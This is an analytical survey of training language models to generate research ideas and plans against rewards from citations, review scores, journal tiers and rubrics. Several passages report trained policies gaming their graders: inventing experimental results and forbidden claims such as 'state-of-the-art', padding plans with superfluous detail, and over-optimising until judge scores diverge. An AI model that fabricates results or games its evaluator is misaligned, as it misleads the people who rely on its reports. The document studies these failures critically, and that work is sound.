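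The main test has 1,000 pairs with wider gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. The judge model compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0. The 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model with no special training for the task, scored 81.6%. The 11-pair difference between the two models could easily be chance.

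Some of the improvement is unrelated to science. The smallest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 5.3% to 61.9%. Its starting score was so far below 25% that the untrained model must have mostly answered by position or given no usable answer. Training must have corrected that as well as teaching it about papers. The two Qwen3 models started far above 25%, so this correction can explain less of their gains.

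### Newer papers, other fields and other measures

Tong and colleagues also tested the judge models on material unlike their training data. The figures are percentages of pairs the models judged correctly in both orders.

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Main test, after training on computer science only | 58.1 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 76.4 |
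| Biology preprints | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| ICLR review scores | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention scores | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |

Simple memory cannot explain the result for 2025, because Alibaba released both Qwen3 models by early August 2025 and the larger one still improved from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from September to December. But Tong and colleagues collected the citation counts for these papers in July 2026, when they were seven to eleven months old. The labels therefore measure early attention, which can differ a good deal from lasting influence.

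Gains transferred between fields but were smaller. After training on computer science alone, the larger model improved from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. In biology, it got nine more pairs right out of 160.

The choice of pairs is much of the reason a model could reach 88.5% on review scores, even though Cortes and Lawrence found only a weak link between NeurIPS scores and later citations. Tong and colleagues dropped ICLR papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers by average rating. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result shows that a model can often tell a clear success from a clear failure by the abstract, but it is not evidence about papers of middling quality, on which human reviewers barely agree.

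Online attention scores come from Altmetric, a company that counts mentions of papers in social media, news, patents and policy documents. Tong and colleagues present the gain on these scores as evidence that the judge learned something general about scientific value, but the gain is equally consistent with the judge having learned which papers get noticed.

### A round robin between ideas

Tong and colleagues next used the 4-billion-parameter judge as a reward model to train a policy on 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. The policy received each paper's title and abstract and generated a title and abstract for a follow-up study.

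GRPO needs a score for each output, but this judge only compares pairs. So every idea in a group meets every other idea, as in a round-robin tournament, and its reward is its share of wins:

reward of an idea = number of wins / (G − 1)

where G is the number of ideas in the group. With four ideas there are six matches. Suppose the judge prefers A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D.

| Idea | Beats | Reward | Advantage |
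|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3/3 = 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | C, D | 2/3 = 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 1/3 = 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0/3 = 0.00 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373, which gives the advantages in the last column.

The average reward over a group of G ideas is always 0.5, regardless of their quality. The ideas play G(G − 1)/2 matches, and each match produces exactly one win. An idea's reward is its number of wins divided by G − 1, so the rewards add up to G/2 and average 0.5. This holds even if the judge's preferences are circular. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three to D, the rewards are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, which still average 0.5. The judge only has to pick one winner for each pair. If it saw a pair in both orders and picked a different winner each time, and neither idea got the win, the average would fall below 0.5.

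The training curve therefore doesn't measure absolute progress. In ordinary RLHF, the average reward rises, which can be misleading, but a flat average is at least a sign that training is not working. Here the average would stay at 0.5 throughout training whether the policy's ideas got much better or much worse. To detect progress, researchers have to compare the policy's ideas with something fixed, such as the starting model's ideas.

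Pairwise comparisons don't record how much better one idea is than another, so the best of four consistently ranked ideas always gets an advantage of +1.34. Tong and colleagues used groups of eight, or 28 matches per group. Eight follow-ups to the same paper by the same policy are probably much closer in quality than two published papers separated by dozens of citations, so the judge is likely to be much less accurate in these matches than it was in testing. Averaging each idea's results over seven opponents removes some of the noise from the judge's errors.

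### What the citation labels added

For each of 200 test papers, the starting model and the trained policy each proposed a follow-up, and a panel of three models chose the better one by majority vote. The 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of the time and a 4-billion-parameter policy 76.5%. On papers published after those used in training, they won 83.0% and 76.0% of the time.

As a control, Tong and colleagues repeated the training with the same 4-billion-parameter model as judge, but did not train the judge on citations. The larger policy trained this way beat its starting model 73.0% of the time. Two equally good policies would each win 50%, so this was an improvement of 23.0 points, compared with 31.5 points using the citation-trained judge. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore required no citation labels. On the later seed papers, the policy trained with the untrained judge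 won 70.5% of the time, which corresponds to a little over 60% of the gain.

Citation labels helped, but most of the improvement came from optimising against the judgements of an ordinary language model. The evaluators may judge ideas similarly, because they were language models too: GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave no reward during training, but they received the same prompt as the reward model, an instruction to name the paper with the higher citation count. No human scored the ideas, and nobody carried any of them out.

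Tong and colleagues defend the panel by pointing to its 84.4% accuracy on their citation benchmark. That benchmark consists of real papers with real results in their abstracts, and the accuracy may not carry over to ideas that a policy has optimised to win such comparisons. The panel's explanations show what it rewarded. In one case, the seed paper argued that training on verifiable rewards mostly sharpens what a model already knows. The starting model suggested broadening the model's range of answers before that training, while the trained policy suggested a bonus for exploring answers the model is uncertain about. All three evaluators chose the bonus. GLM-5's reason was that researchers adopt and cite changes to a reward function more quickly than methods that alter the underlying model. Gemini 3 Pro called the idea more elegant and "better-branded". Ease of adoption and a good name may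 be sound predictors of citations, but they are different from scientific worth.

The trained policy also competed with the three larger models, which again served as the evaluators. It won 61.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. Its average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. That is a large increase for a policy of this size, but the measure has all the same weaknesses.

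### Separating the idea from its goal

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise this approach on two main grounds. First, a label that only names the more cited paper discards the size of the citation gap. Second, the two papers in a pair usually pursue different goals, so the judge can pick the winner from the popularity of the topic or the phrasing of the results without considering whether either idea suits its purpose.

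Kale and colleagues trained their own reward model, which takes a research goal and an idea as separate inputs. They had a language model write two paragraphs about each of 100,000 computer-science papers from 2010 to 2024, one on the problem and one on the proposed method, and instructed it to leave out results and claims of superiority. They then divided each paper's citations by its age and used the result to sort the papers into five ordered classes. Papers in the lowest class have at most about a third of a citation a year, and the boundaries between the other classes are at 5, 15 and 40. They trained the reward model on half of the papers and the policy on the other half, so that the policy could not benefit from examples that the reward model had memorised.

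The reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, put 48.0% of test papers in the right class and 90.6% within one class of it. The figures for GPT-5 without special training were 27.7% and 75.3%. The five classes are nearly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

Some of that accuracy may come from a paper's choice of problem. Kale and colleagues also tried basic statistical models that use only the words in the text. One of these, a logistic regression, was right 34.5% of the time when given only the goal, 35.6% when given only the idea and 36.2% when given both. For a model of this kind, the choice of problem is nearly as informative as the proposed solution. One likely reason is that the labels adjust for a paper's age but not for its subject, so papers on popular topics are more likely to be in a high class.

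The policy writes four ideas for one given goal, and GRPO rewards each idea relative to the other three. Whatever the reward model has learned about popular goals therefore affects all four similarly and mostly cancels out. The reward model has to rank different ideas for the same goal, and the 48.0% figure does not measure that ability. Nor can the reward model learn this directly from its training data. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the data never contain two solutions to the same problem with different citation records. Kale and colleagues' criticism of Tong and colleagues therefore applies in part to the data Kale and colleagues use themselves.

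Kale and colleagues did hold the goal constant in their evaluation. They gave an evaluator model the goal, the original paper's idea and citation class, and the generated idea, and the model judged whether the generated idea would have comparable or greater impact. They used three evaluators on 7,472 goals. The table gives the percentage of ideas that passed for the starting model, for the same model after it learned to imitate the published ideas, and after reinforcement learning.

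| Evaluator | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45 | 4.80 | 19.90 |
| GPT-4o | 32.66 | 27.30 | 50.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60 | 59.53 | 81.80 |
| Majority of the three | 30.66 | 26.61 | 51.66 |

All three evaluators rank the reinforcement-learning policy first by a wide margin, and with so many goals the difference cannot be sampling error. But they disagree widely about how many of its ideas match or beat the published work: more than four in five according to GPT-4.1, and only one in five according to GPT-5.1. The percentages can therefore be used to rank the three models, but they are nearly useless for estimating how many good ideas any of them produces.

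The evaluators' instructions may also favour the trained policy for a reason unrelated to impact. They ask for a specific idea with a clear mechanism and tell the evaluator to reject anything vague. Kale and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning made the ideas more specific, with named modules and more engineering detail. The added detail improves an idea if the design makes sense, but it can also mislead evaluators, as mathematical complexity misled the human experts in the forecasting study by Wen and colleagues.

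### Results from studies that nobody ran

One printed example concerns face anti-spoofing, which means detecting when someone holds up a photograph or wears a mask to fool a face-recognition camera. The goal was to adapt a vision transformer, a type of image model, to colour, infrared and depth images without much labelled data. The starting model generated a standard design with a separate encoder for each kind of image. The reinforcement-learning policy generated MAViT, a system with an input processor, a fusion block, two pre-training tasks and a two-stage tuning procedure.

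The policy also wrote that MAViT achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with far fewer labelled samples than traditional methods. It invented these results, since MAViT does not exist. The prompt had forbidden expected outcomes and certain words, including "novel", "superior" and "state-of-the-art", but all three words appear in the answer. The starting model's answer contains no invented results. Kale and colleagues attribute the MAViT idea's success to its concrete and specialised design, and their commentary does not mention the invented results.

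A single example cannot show how often this happens or whether the reward model rewarded it. Other printed ideas from the same policy make milder claims, such as high accuracy. But there is good reason to expect the problem wherever the training labels come from finished papers. Strong results help a paper win citations, and in a real abstract they are evidence that the idea worked. A policy can write the same sentence without having any results. If the reward model has learned to associate such sentences with success, adding them is reward hacking. Kale and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a language model to remove results from the descriptions on which they trained the reward model, but it may have missed some.

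Tong and colleagues took no such precaution. They trained their judge on complete abstracts and required their policy to write an abstract as if for a typical academic paper. In the example about training on verifiable rewards, the trained policy's abstract reports invented gains in mathematics, programming and science. The starting model's abstract also reports successful experiments that were invented, so the habit of inventing results came before the training. The evaluators were therefore comparing imaginary findings.

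An earlier project, *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), trained a policy to write entire machine-learning papers and instructed it to fabricate the experimental results, because running real experiments would have slowed the training. A second model, CycleReviewer, scored the papers. It had been trained on reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. The policy wrote three papers on each topic, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair for a training method related to direct preference optimisation.

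CycleReviewer seemed to be a good judge. On real submissions, its scores differed from the average of the human reviewers by 0.92 points, while a single human reviewer differed from the others by 1.16. Training against it raised the policy's average score only slightly, from 5.12 to 5.36. Selection raised the average much more, to 7.02 when the policy wrote 100 papers and CycleReviewer picked the best. That is far above the 5.69 that CycleReviewer gave to papers that conferences had accepted.

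Three human experts then read papers chosen in this way and gave them an average score of 4.8. That year, human reviewers gave ICLR submissions an average of 5.5 and accepted papers an average of 6.4. CycleReviewer had therefore rated the selected papers well above published work, while the experts rated them below the average submission. The experts may have been stricter than conference reviewers, but that is very unlikely to explain the reversed ranking. CycleReviewer was accurate on human papers, but not on papers that had been picked from a hundred attempts for their high CycleReviewer scores. It also had no way to distinguish fabricated results from real ones.

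*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated reviewing, describes CycleResearcher as a closed loop of research, review and refinement. Several later systems in the survey apply reinforcement learning to the reviews instead, rewarding criticism that is relevant and useful to the author.

### Review scores and journal rankings as labels

The clear advantage of review scores over citations is that they exist within months of a paper's submission. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaResearch*, used them in a system that invents algorithms by proposing an idea, writing a program and running it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to predict an ICLR paper's average review score from its abstract, using 24,445 records from 2017 to 2024. They then tested whether it could predict which of 100 papers from the 2025 conference had scored above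 5.5.

The model was right 72.0% of the time. Three researchers with reviewing experience reached 65.0%, GPT-5 53.0% and the model before fine-tuning 37.0%. The model's lead over the researchers is seven papers out of 100, too few to establish that it is better. The researchers were also guessing other reviewers' scores from an abstract, a task the model had learned from over 24,000 examples.

AlphaResearch used the model only to filter ideas, not to reward the policy. It discarded any idea whose predicted score fell below a threshold before writing code for it. In one experiment, on packing circles into a square, the filter rejected 151 ideas. Yu and colleagues ran them anyway and 108 failed to execute, which they count as 71.5% accuracy. But they report that only 28.9% of executed ideas for this problem succeeded. If that figure covers the ideas that passed the filter, as the wording suggests,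 about 71% of those failed too, and the filter did no better than discarding ideas at random. Whether a program runs is also a crude test of an idea. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that review scores reflect how novel, sound and clear a paper seems on submission, and may not match how useful it turns out to be.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, use the prestige of the journal a paper appeared in as the training signal. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige. A fixed procedure reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without methods, results, authors or journal. They fine-tuned models on 2,000 to 5,600 pitches per field and had them predict the tier of new ones. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the accuracy of the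 best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. Their majority verdict named the correct journal tier for 41.6% of the pitches on which they did not tie, compared with 59.2% for the best fine-tuned model and an average of 31.1% for 11 leading general models. Journals accept papers partly for their methods and findings, which the pitches leave out, so even a perfect judge of ideas would often name the wrong tier.

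It is unclear what the models learned instead. Gong and colleagues argue that superficial features don't give the tier away, because general models score close to chance. But fine-tuning could teach a model such features, including which topics and styles of theorising each journal favours. When they shortened the management pitches to bare statements of the idea, the score of their smallest GPT-4.1 model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it had relied heavily on the framing. The full-sized GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had learned something that still works on plain statements.

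Reinforcement learning on the same labels, with written reasoning before each answer, reached only 40.3%. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit and that spelling out reasons makes it worse. Tong and colleagues obtained good results with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, but their task was to choose between two papers rather than assign one of four tiers, so the two studies do not settle which method suits this kind of label.

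### Popularity, visibility and prestige

Gong and colleagues object to citations as labels because they take years to accumulate, depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks, and are unknown to reviewers when they decide on a paper. Journal tiers avoid the delay, but they measure prestige too. Gong and colleagues also checked their rankings against citation statistics in seven of the eight fields. They accept that a model trained on such records may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

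Some of these influences can be controlled. Matching papers by subject category and date removes most of the effect of age and of differences between fields. To control for the popularity of narrower topics, Tong and colleagues built 245 pairs of papers whose titles and abstracts were close in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. To control for the authors' standing, they built 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer-science professor, in the same subject category and the same quarter of the same year. Training still improved both Qwen3 judges on both sets, by between 8.3 and 11.8 points.

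So the judge models learned more than which topics are fashionable and which professors are famous. They may have learned some of that too, since the gains are smaller than the 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test, but the sets also differ in other ways. The controls are imperfect because two papers by one professor can have different co-authors, come from different projects and get very different amounts of publicity.

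An abstract can also reveal a famous name, which none of the controls remove. One test pair matched a framework for extracting information from scientific documents with Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models. The 30-billion-parameter judge correctly chose the Gemini report, and its written reasoning mentioned Google's "brand power" and the media attention that the release would have attracted. It described the other paper as a strong research contribution. This reasoning is excellent for predicting citations but useless for teaching a policy which ideas are worth pursuing, because the policy cannot give its proposal Google's reputation. It can only imitate features that tend to accompany success, such as a catchy system name and a claim to wide application.

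Standards also change over time. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles published after June 2025. Its accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent papers, and it placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Citation labels also go out of date, since a topic that attracted hundreds of citations in 2018 may now be exhausted. Tong and colleagues note that some important papers receive few citations at first. A judge trained before those citations arrive learns to underrate such papers.

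Adjusting citation counts cannot make up for the absence of ideas that never became papers. Researchers abandon projects that do not work, and most of these leave no abstract or citations. A judge trained on published papers therefore compares ideas that worked well enough to be written up, but the policy it rewards can propose anything, including ideas that would have failed in the first week.

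## Training on written grading criteria

Citation counts and review scores show that one paper did better than another, but not which features made the difference. A reward model trained on them has to infer those features, and it can wrongly reward a catchy name or a claim of strong results. Rubrics reduce the need for this inference by listing what a good output should contain.

### From one verdict to several

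A judge who gives a single mark can let one strong impression decide it. In the reviews that Si and colleagues collected in 2024, overall scores closely followed excitement and barely reflected feasibility. If feasibility is a separate criterion with a fixed weight, an exciting proposal has to earn those marks separately. Narrow questions are also easier for a weak judge. A small model that cannot reliably pick the better of two plans may still detect that one has no control group.

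Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists as the reward for reinforcement learning on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. A judge model then decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight:

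reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With a single criterion that checks the answer against a known correct one, the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose answer A uses the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq, while answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why but leaves out the formula.

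| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the working, then adjusts the dose for safety | Important | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | yes | yes |
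| Recognises the acidosis as severe | Optional | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| Warns against correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | no | yes |

Answer A scores 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 and answer B scores 3.6/5.3 = 0.68. The ranking is right, but A still gets more than a third of the marks even though it recommends about five times the safe dose. In a weighted sum, marks from other criteria can make up for a fault that ruins the answer. A research plan could likewise meet nine out of ten criteria and still describe an experiment that cannot work.

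Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten, which trained slightly better policies than the fixed sum. They compared this reward with others on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test that grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge model had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
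| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge only a reference answer brought 7.8 of the 12.0 points gained, so a large part of the benefit came from telling the judge what a good answer looks like, in whatever form. Policies trained on rubrics also have an advantage on HealthBench because it uses rubrics itself. Their relative gain over policies trained on a single unaided mark was up to 31% on HealthBench, but at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The exact weights seem to matter little, since removing the category labels did no harm (38.8% without them and 37.2% with them). The choice of criteria mattered more, since using a fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than tailoring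 the list to each question.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, argues that splitting quality into criteria lets us check it where no verifiable reward exists. That depends on good criteria. Medical questions often have an accepted answer that a model can derive criteria from, but open research goals do not.

### Turning papers into goals and criteria

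*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) derived its grading criteria from finished papers. The policy receives a research goal with its constraints and writes a plan for achieving it. This task is narrower than proposing ideas, because people still decide whether the goal is worth pursuing.

The extraction begins with Llama 4 Maverick, which reads a paper and describes up to three insights in it. For each insight, the model writes a research goal describing the problem the researchers faced before they had the insight, a list of 15 criteria, and a reference solution summarising what they did. Its instructions are to write criteria about features that any good plan must have, especially ones that are easy to miss. It must leave out minor details, because a problem can have several valid solutions, and results, because nobody can know them in advance.

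A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, removes the five weakest or most repetitive criteria, checks that the goal does not give away the solution, and grades the reference solution. It then keeps the best of the three sets. This process produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, each from a different paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICLR. It also produced similar collections from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

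One goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. It calls for a fully automated system that keeps revising the documentation in the light of the models' experience. Half of the ten criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. The other half cover points that the goal leaves out:

- learning by trial and error
- exploring a wide variety of uses
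- stopping when successive versions of the documentation barely differ
- handling complicated combinations of parameters
- working with different language models

The criteria exclude results, so inventing results can raise the policy's reward less than it could under a judge trained on citations. The policy is also instructed not to claim that it has run any experiments.

### Marking with the answers at hand

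The grader is a frozen copy of the starting model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. It is given the ten criteria and the reference solution, while the policy is given only the goal. Goel and colleagues call this extra material privileged information, and it makes grading much easier than planning. To satisfy the criterion about when to stop, the policy must identify endless revision as a possible harm and devise a safeguard, while the grader only has to check whether the plan contains one. A model can therefore reward a copy of itself for a step that it would rarely have produced without the criteria. This advantage does not extend to faults outside the rubric, which the grader has to detect with no more knowledge than the policy had at the start.

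A plan can also mention a feature without providing it. The grader therefore begins by listing the plan's weaknesses, then tests the part of the plan relevant to each criterion against seven general guidelines:

1. It covers everything in the criterion.
2. It explains in detail how to do the work.
3. It has no overlooked flaws.
4. It gives convincing reasons for its choices.
5. It avoids needless cost and effort.
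6. It raises no ethical problems.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

A criterion counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation, so a single inconsistency can fail a plan on that criterion. For example, the starting model's plan for the documentation project claimed to need no human annotation but relied on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits. GPT-5, one of three stronger models used for evaluation, failed the plan on the full-automation criterion because of this inconsistency, while Claude 4 Sonnet passed it.

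The reward is the fraction of criteria satisfied, minus 1 if the final plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required tags. A plan that satisfies six of ten criteria earns 0.6 within the limit and −0.4 beyond it, so satisfying more criteria can never make up for exceeding the limit. Goel and colleagues introduced the limit after early training runs produced much longer plans. A longer plan is likely to touch on more criteria, and model judges tend to favour long answers. The limit does not apply to the policy's reasoning before it writes the plan, and it does not prevent the policy from packing more components into 750 words.

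### The experts' comparison

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained model and the starting model for 100 test goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, and each had 45 minutes per judgement, or 225 hours in total.

| Question | Share won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
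| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of ten, on a scale where the experts used 8 to mean a clear plan with only minor mistakes. The preference for the trained model is well beyond chance, and it came from people who had no part in the training.

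All three experts chose the trained model on 31 goals and rejected it on two. This result adds nothing to the 70% figure. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model on every goal, all three would choose it on about 34 goals in 100 (0.7³ = 0.343) and reject it on about three. The result is therefore no evidence that the experts agreed about *which* goals the trained model had handled better.

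The answers about research outcomes also deserve caution, since nobody carried out the plans. The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance at a similar forecast. The trained model did best at respecting the stated constraints, which experts can judge more reliably because they can compare the plan with the goal.

The trained model did worse on clarity and feasibility, which matters to anyone who has to carry out its plans. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out model-written proposals, some plans proved too expensive or awkward to follow, and reviewers of the proposals had mostly missed such problems. Here the experts noticed the problems but still preferred the more complicated plans overall. They said the trained model's plans included more rigorous evaluation, while the starting model's plans were simpler but often were vague or broke a constraint.

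Only models judged the comparisons for medicine and the other sciences. On the machine-learning plans, the models' majority verdict matched the experts' 69.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.297. The correction is large because both groups usually preferred the trained model, so they would often have agreed by chance. The models were also far stricter about individual criteria. When the experts considered a criterion satisfied, a model judge agreed less than half the time.

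The same judge can reach opposite conclusions when it counts satisfied criteria and when it compares whole plans. By Claude 4 Sonnet's grading, training raised the share of criteria satisfied on medical goals from 38.8% to 43.5%. But when it compared whole plans from before and after training, it preferred the trained model's plan only 28.5% of the time. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's plan 60.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 69.1% of the time. The gain in medicine is therefore much less certain than it appears from the rubric scores.

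Training on one field also raised rubric scores in others. The model trained on medical goals did better on preprints in the quantitative sciences than the model trained on those preprints. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models learned what makes plans good in general, but the result would look the same if the models had learned what graders like in general.

### Which parts of the method mattered

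Goel and colleagues trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter policy in several ways to test the parts of the method separately. Claude 4 Sonnet graded the plans.

| Training | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitation of the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward, no KL penalty | 29.7% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 23.3% |
| No KL penalty, general guidelines only | 20.9% |
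| No KL penalty, specific criteria only | 19.8% |

Imitation made the model worse even though the reference solutions scored 24.1%. The model copied their style, including their opening word, but stopped meeting requirements stated in the goal. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a milder effect in *PaperGym*, a later project that also trained on criteria from papers. Imitation lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's average over five tests by about one point. They attribute this to training the model towards a single solution when a research question can have many valid plans.

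The reference solutions' score looks strangely low, since they describe the work the criteria came from. Goel and colleagues explain that Llama 4 Maverick left out important details and reasons when it wrote the summaries. The trained model's score of 29.7% therefore does not mean that it planned better than the original researchers.

The full method, which trains on both specific criteria and general guidelines, scored higher than training on either alone, partly because the test also uses both. When model judges compared whole plans, they still preferred the full method 63.4% of the time over general guidelines alone and 69.1% of the time over specific criteria alone. But on feasibility, it won only 16.2% and 28.6% of those comparisons, respectively. The stricter reward made its plans harder to carry out, even compared with those of other trained policies.

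Removing the KL penalty added 6.4 points, though it also made it easier for the policy to exploit the grader. Goel and colleagues read the resulting plans and saw more specific detail, fewer unsupported claims and no obvious reward hacking. With the penalty in place, replacing a 4-billion-parameter grader with the 30-billion one also raised the score, from 21.7% to 23.3%.

### The scores part company

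During the main training run, the policy's score from a frozen copy of itself kept rising. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose with it at first, but the two began to diverge at about step 120. The policy was over-optimising against its grader, even though the grader had detailed criteria and a reference solution. Plans from late in the run contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The frozen copy rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as less so. The experts' low marks for feasibility support Claude 4 Sonnet's assessment.

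Goel and colleagues kept the model from step 100. Claude 4 Sonnet was useful as a held-out judge but an imperfect guide to what people wanted. Its overall preferences matched the experts' majority on 50.0% of the machine-learning goals, with a kappa of 0.08. It had also helped to select the criteria. The expert study shows that the step 100 model improved on the starting model, but the experts did not judge the model from any other step of training, so they might have preferred step 60 or step 140.

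A developer training the strongest model available cannot use this safeguard, because no stronger grader exists. Goel and colleagues were training a fairly small model and could consult stronger ones. Grading with a copy of the policy gives no warning, because the copy's scores rise throughout training. Another company's model of similar strength could serve as a held-out judge, but it might share the same blind spots. Goel and colleagues accept that human experts would have to do the checking. At 225 hours per comparison, testing five stages of a single training run against the starting model would take 1,125 hours.

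### Criticism in words

When the grader finds a plan too vague, it writes down where and why, but the policy receives only a number. *EvoIdeator* (2026), from researchers at Huawei and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes a way to use the written explanation as well. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, reads a research question and a short literature review and drafts an idea. A judge model checks every draft against the same nine criteria. The five primary criteria concern scientific rigour: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, risks and a testable method. The four secondary criteria are innovation, writing, layout and length.

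For each criterion that the draft fails, the judge quotes the faulty passage, describes the problem and proposes a small correction. The policy then revises the draft, and the judge grades it again. The training reward is the sum of the drafts' scores, so the policy earns more reward both for a good first attempt and for using the criticism well. The judge grades each criterion separately so that polished writing doesn't hide a weak method.

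The reward prioritises rigour by counting only the five primary criteria when an idea meets at least four of them, and all nine criteria otherwise. If the code follows the formula as printed, the policy sometimes loses reward by becoming more rigorous. An idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones scores 7, but meeting a fourth primary criterion lowers its score to 4. An idea that meets all nine scores only 5.

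DeepSeek-V3.2, which had not supplied the training reward, graded ideas for 96 test questions. The table shows the average number of criteria met out of eight. It leaves out layout, on which every model was nearly perfect.

| | First draft | After written criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.45 | 4.34 |
| Trained model | 3.10 | 4.81 |

One round of criticism helped far more than training did, raising the share of the starting model's ideas with a clearly stated problem from 5% to 91%. Neither model improved its draft when asked to revise it without criticism. Training produced better first drafts, but it did not make the model better at using criticism, since the starting model gained slightly more from criticism than the trained model did.

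These gains show better compliance with the checklist and may not mean better ideas. The criticism describes how to correct each failed criterion, and the next grading checks for that correction. A sentence about a backup plan can satisfy the criterion on risk whether or not the backup would work. No human judged the ideas. Experts can object to things that no checklist mentions, so their criticism might have quite different effects. The style of the criticism also mattered. Feedback from Gemini 3 Flash helped the trained model less than feedback from a much smaller DeepSeek model related to the judge used in training.

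### Good plans that take another route

Unlike a checklist that applies to every idea, criteria taken from one finished paper can favour a particular solution, because the model that writes them is given the paper's solution. Goel and colleagues tried to limit this by telling their grader that the reference solution is only one possible approach and that other design choices are acceptable if they are valid and justified. But this instruction does not help when a criterion names a particular design choice.

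In the documentation example, the starting model's plan was to collect records of real tool use, look for places where they contradicted the documentation, and test each revision before accepting it. The plan failed the criteria on trial and error, varied exploration and when to stop under all three graders, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The first two objections have substance because records of use will never reveal a problem with a feature so badly documented that no model tries it, a point made in Gemini's assessment. The third is more debatable because the plan did guard against needless changes, by waiting for several consistent observations and testing every revision, although the criterion called for a comparison of successive versions.

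The trained model's plan for the same goal includes a simulated user that invents tool calls, tries them and records the results. The policy had never seen this rubric, yet it had moved towards the approach the rubric favours. That may be because active testing is the better method, or because it is common in the published papers behind the training rubrics, and we cannot tell which from the reward.

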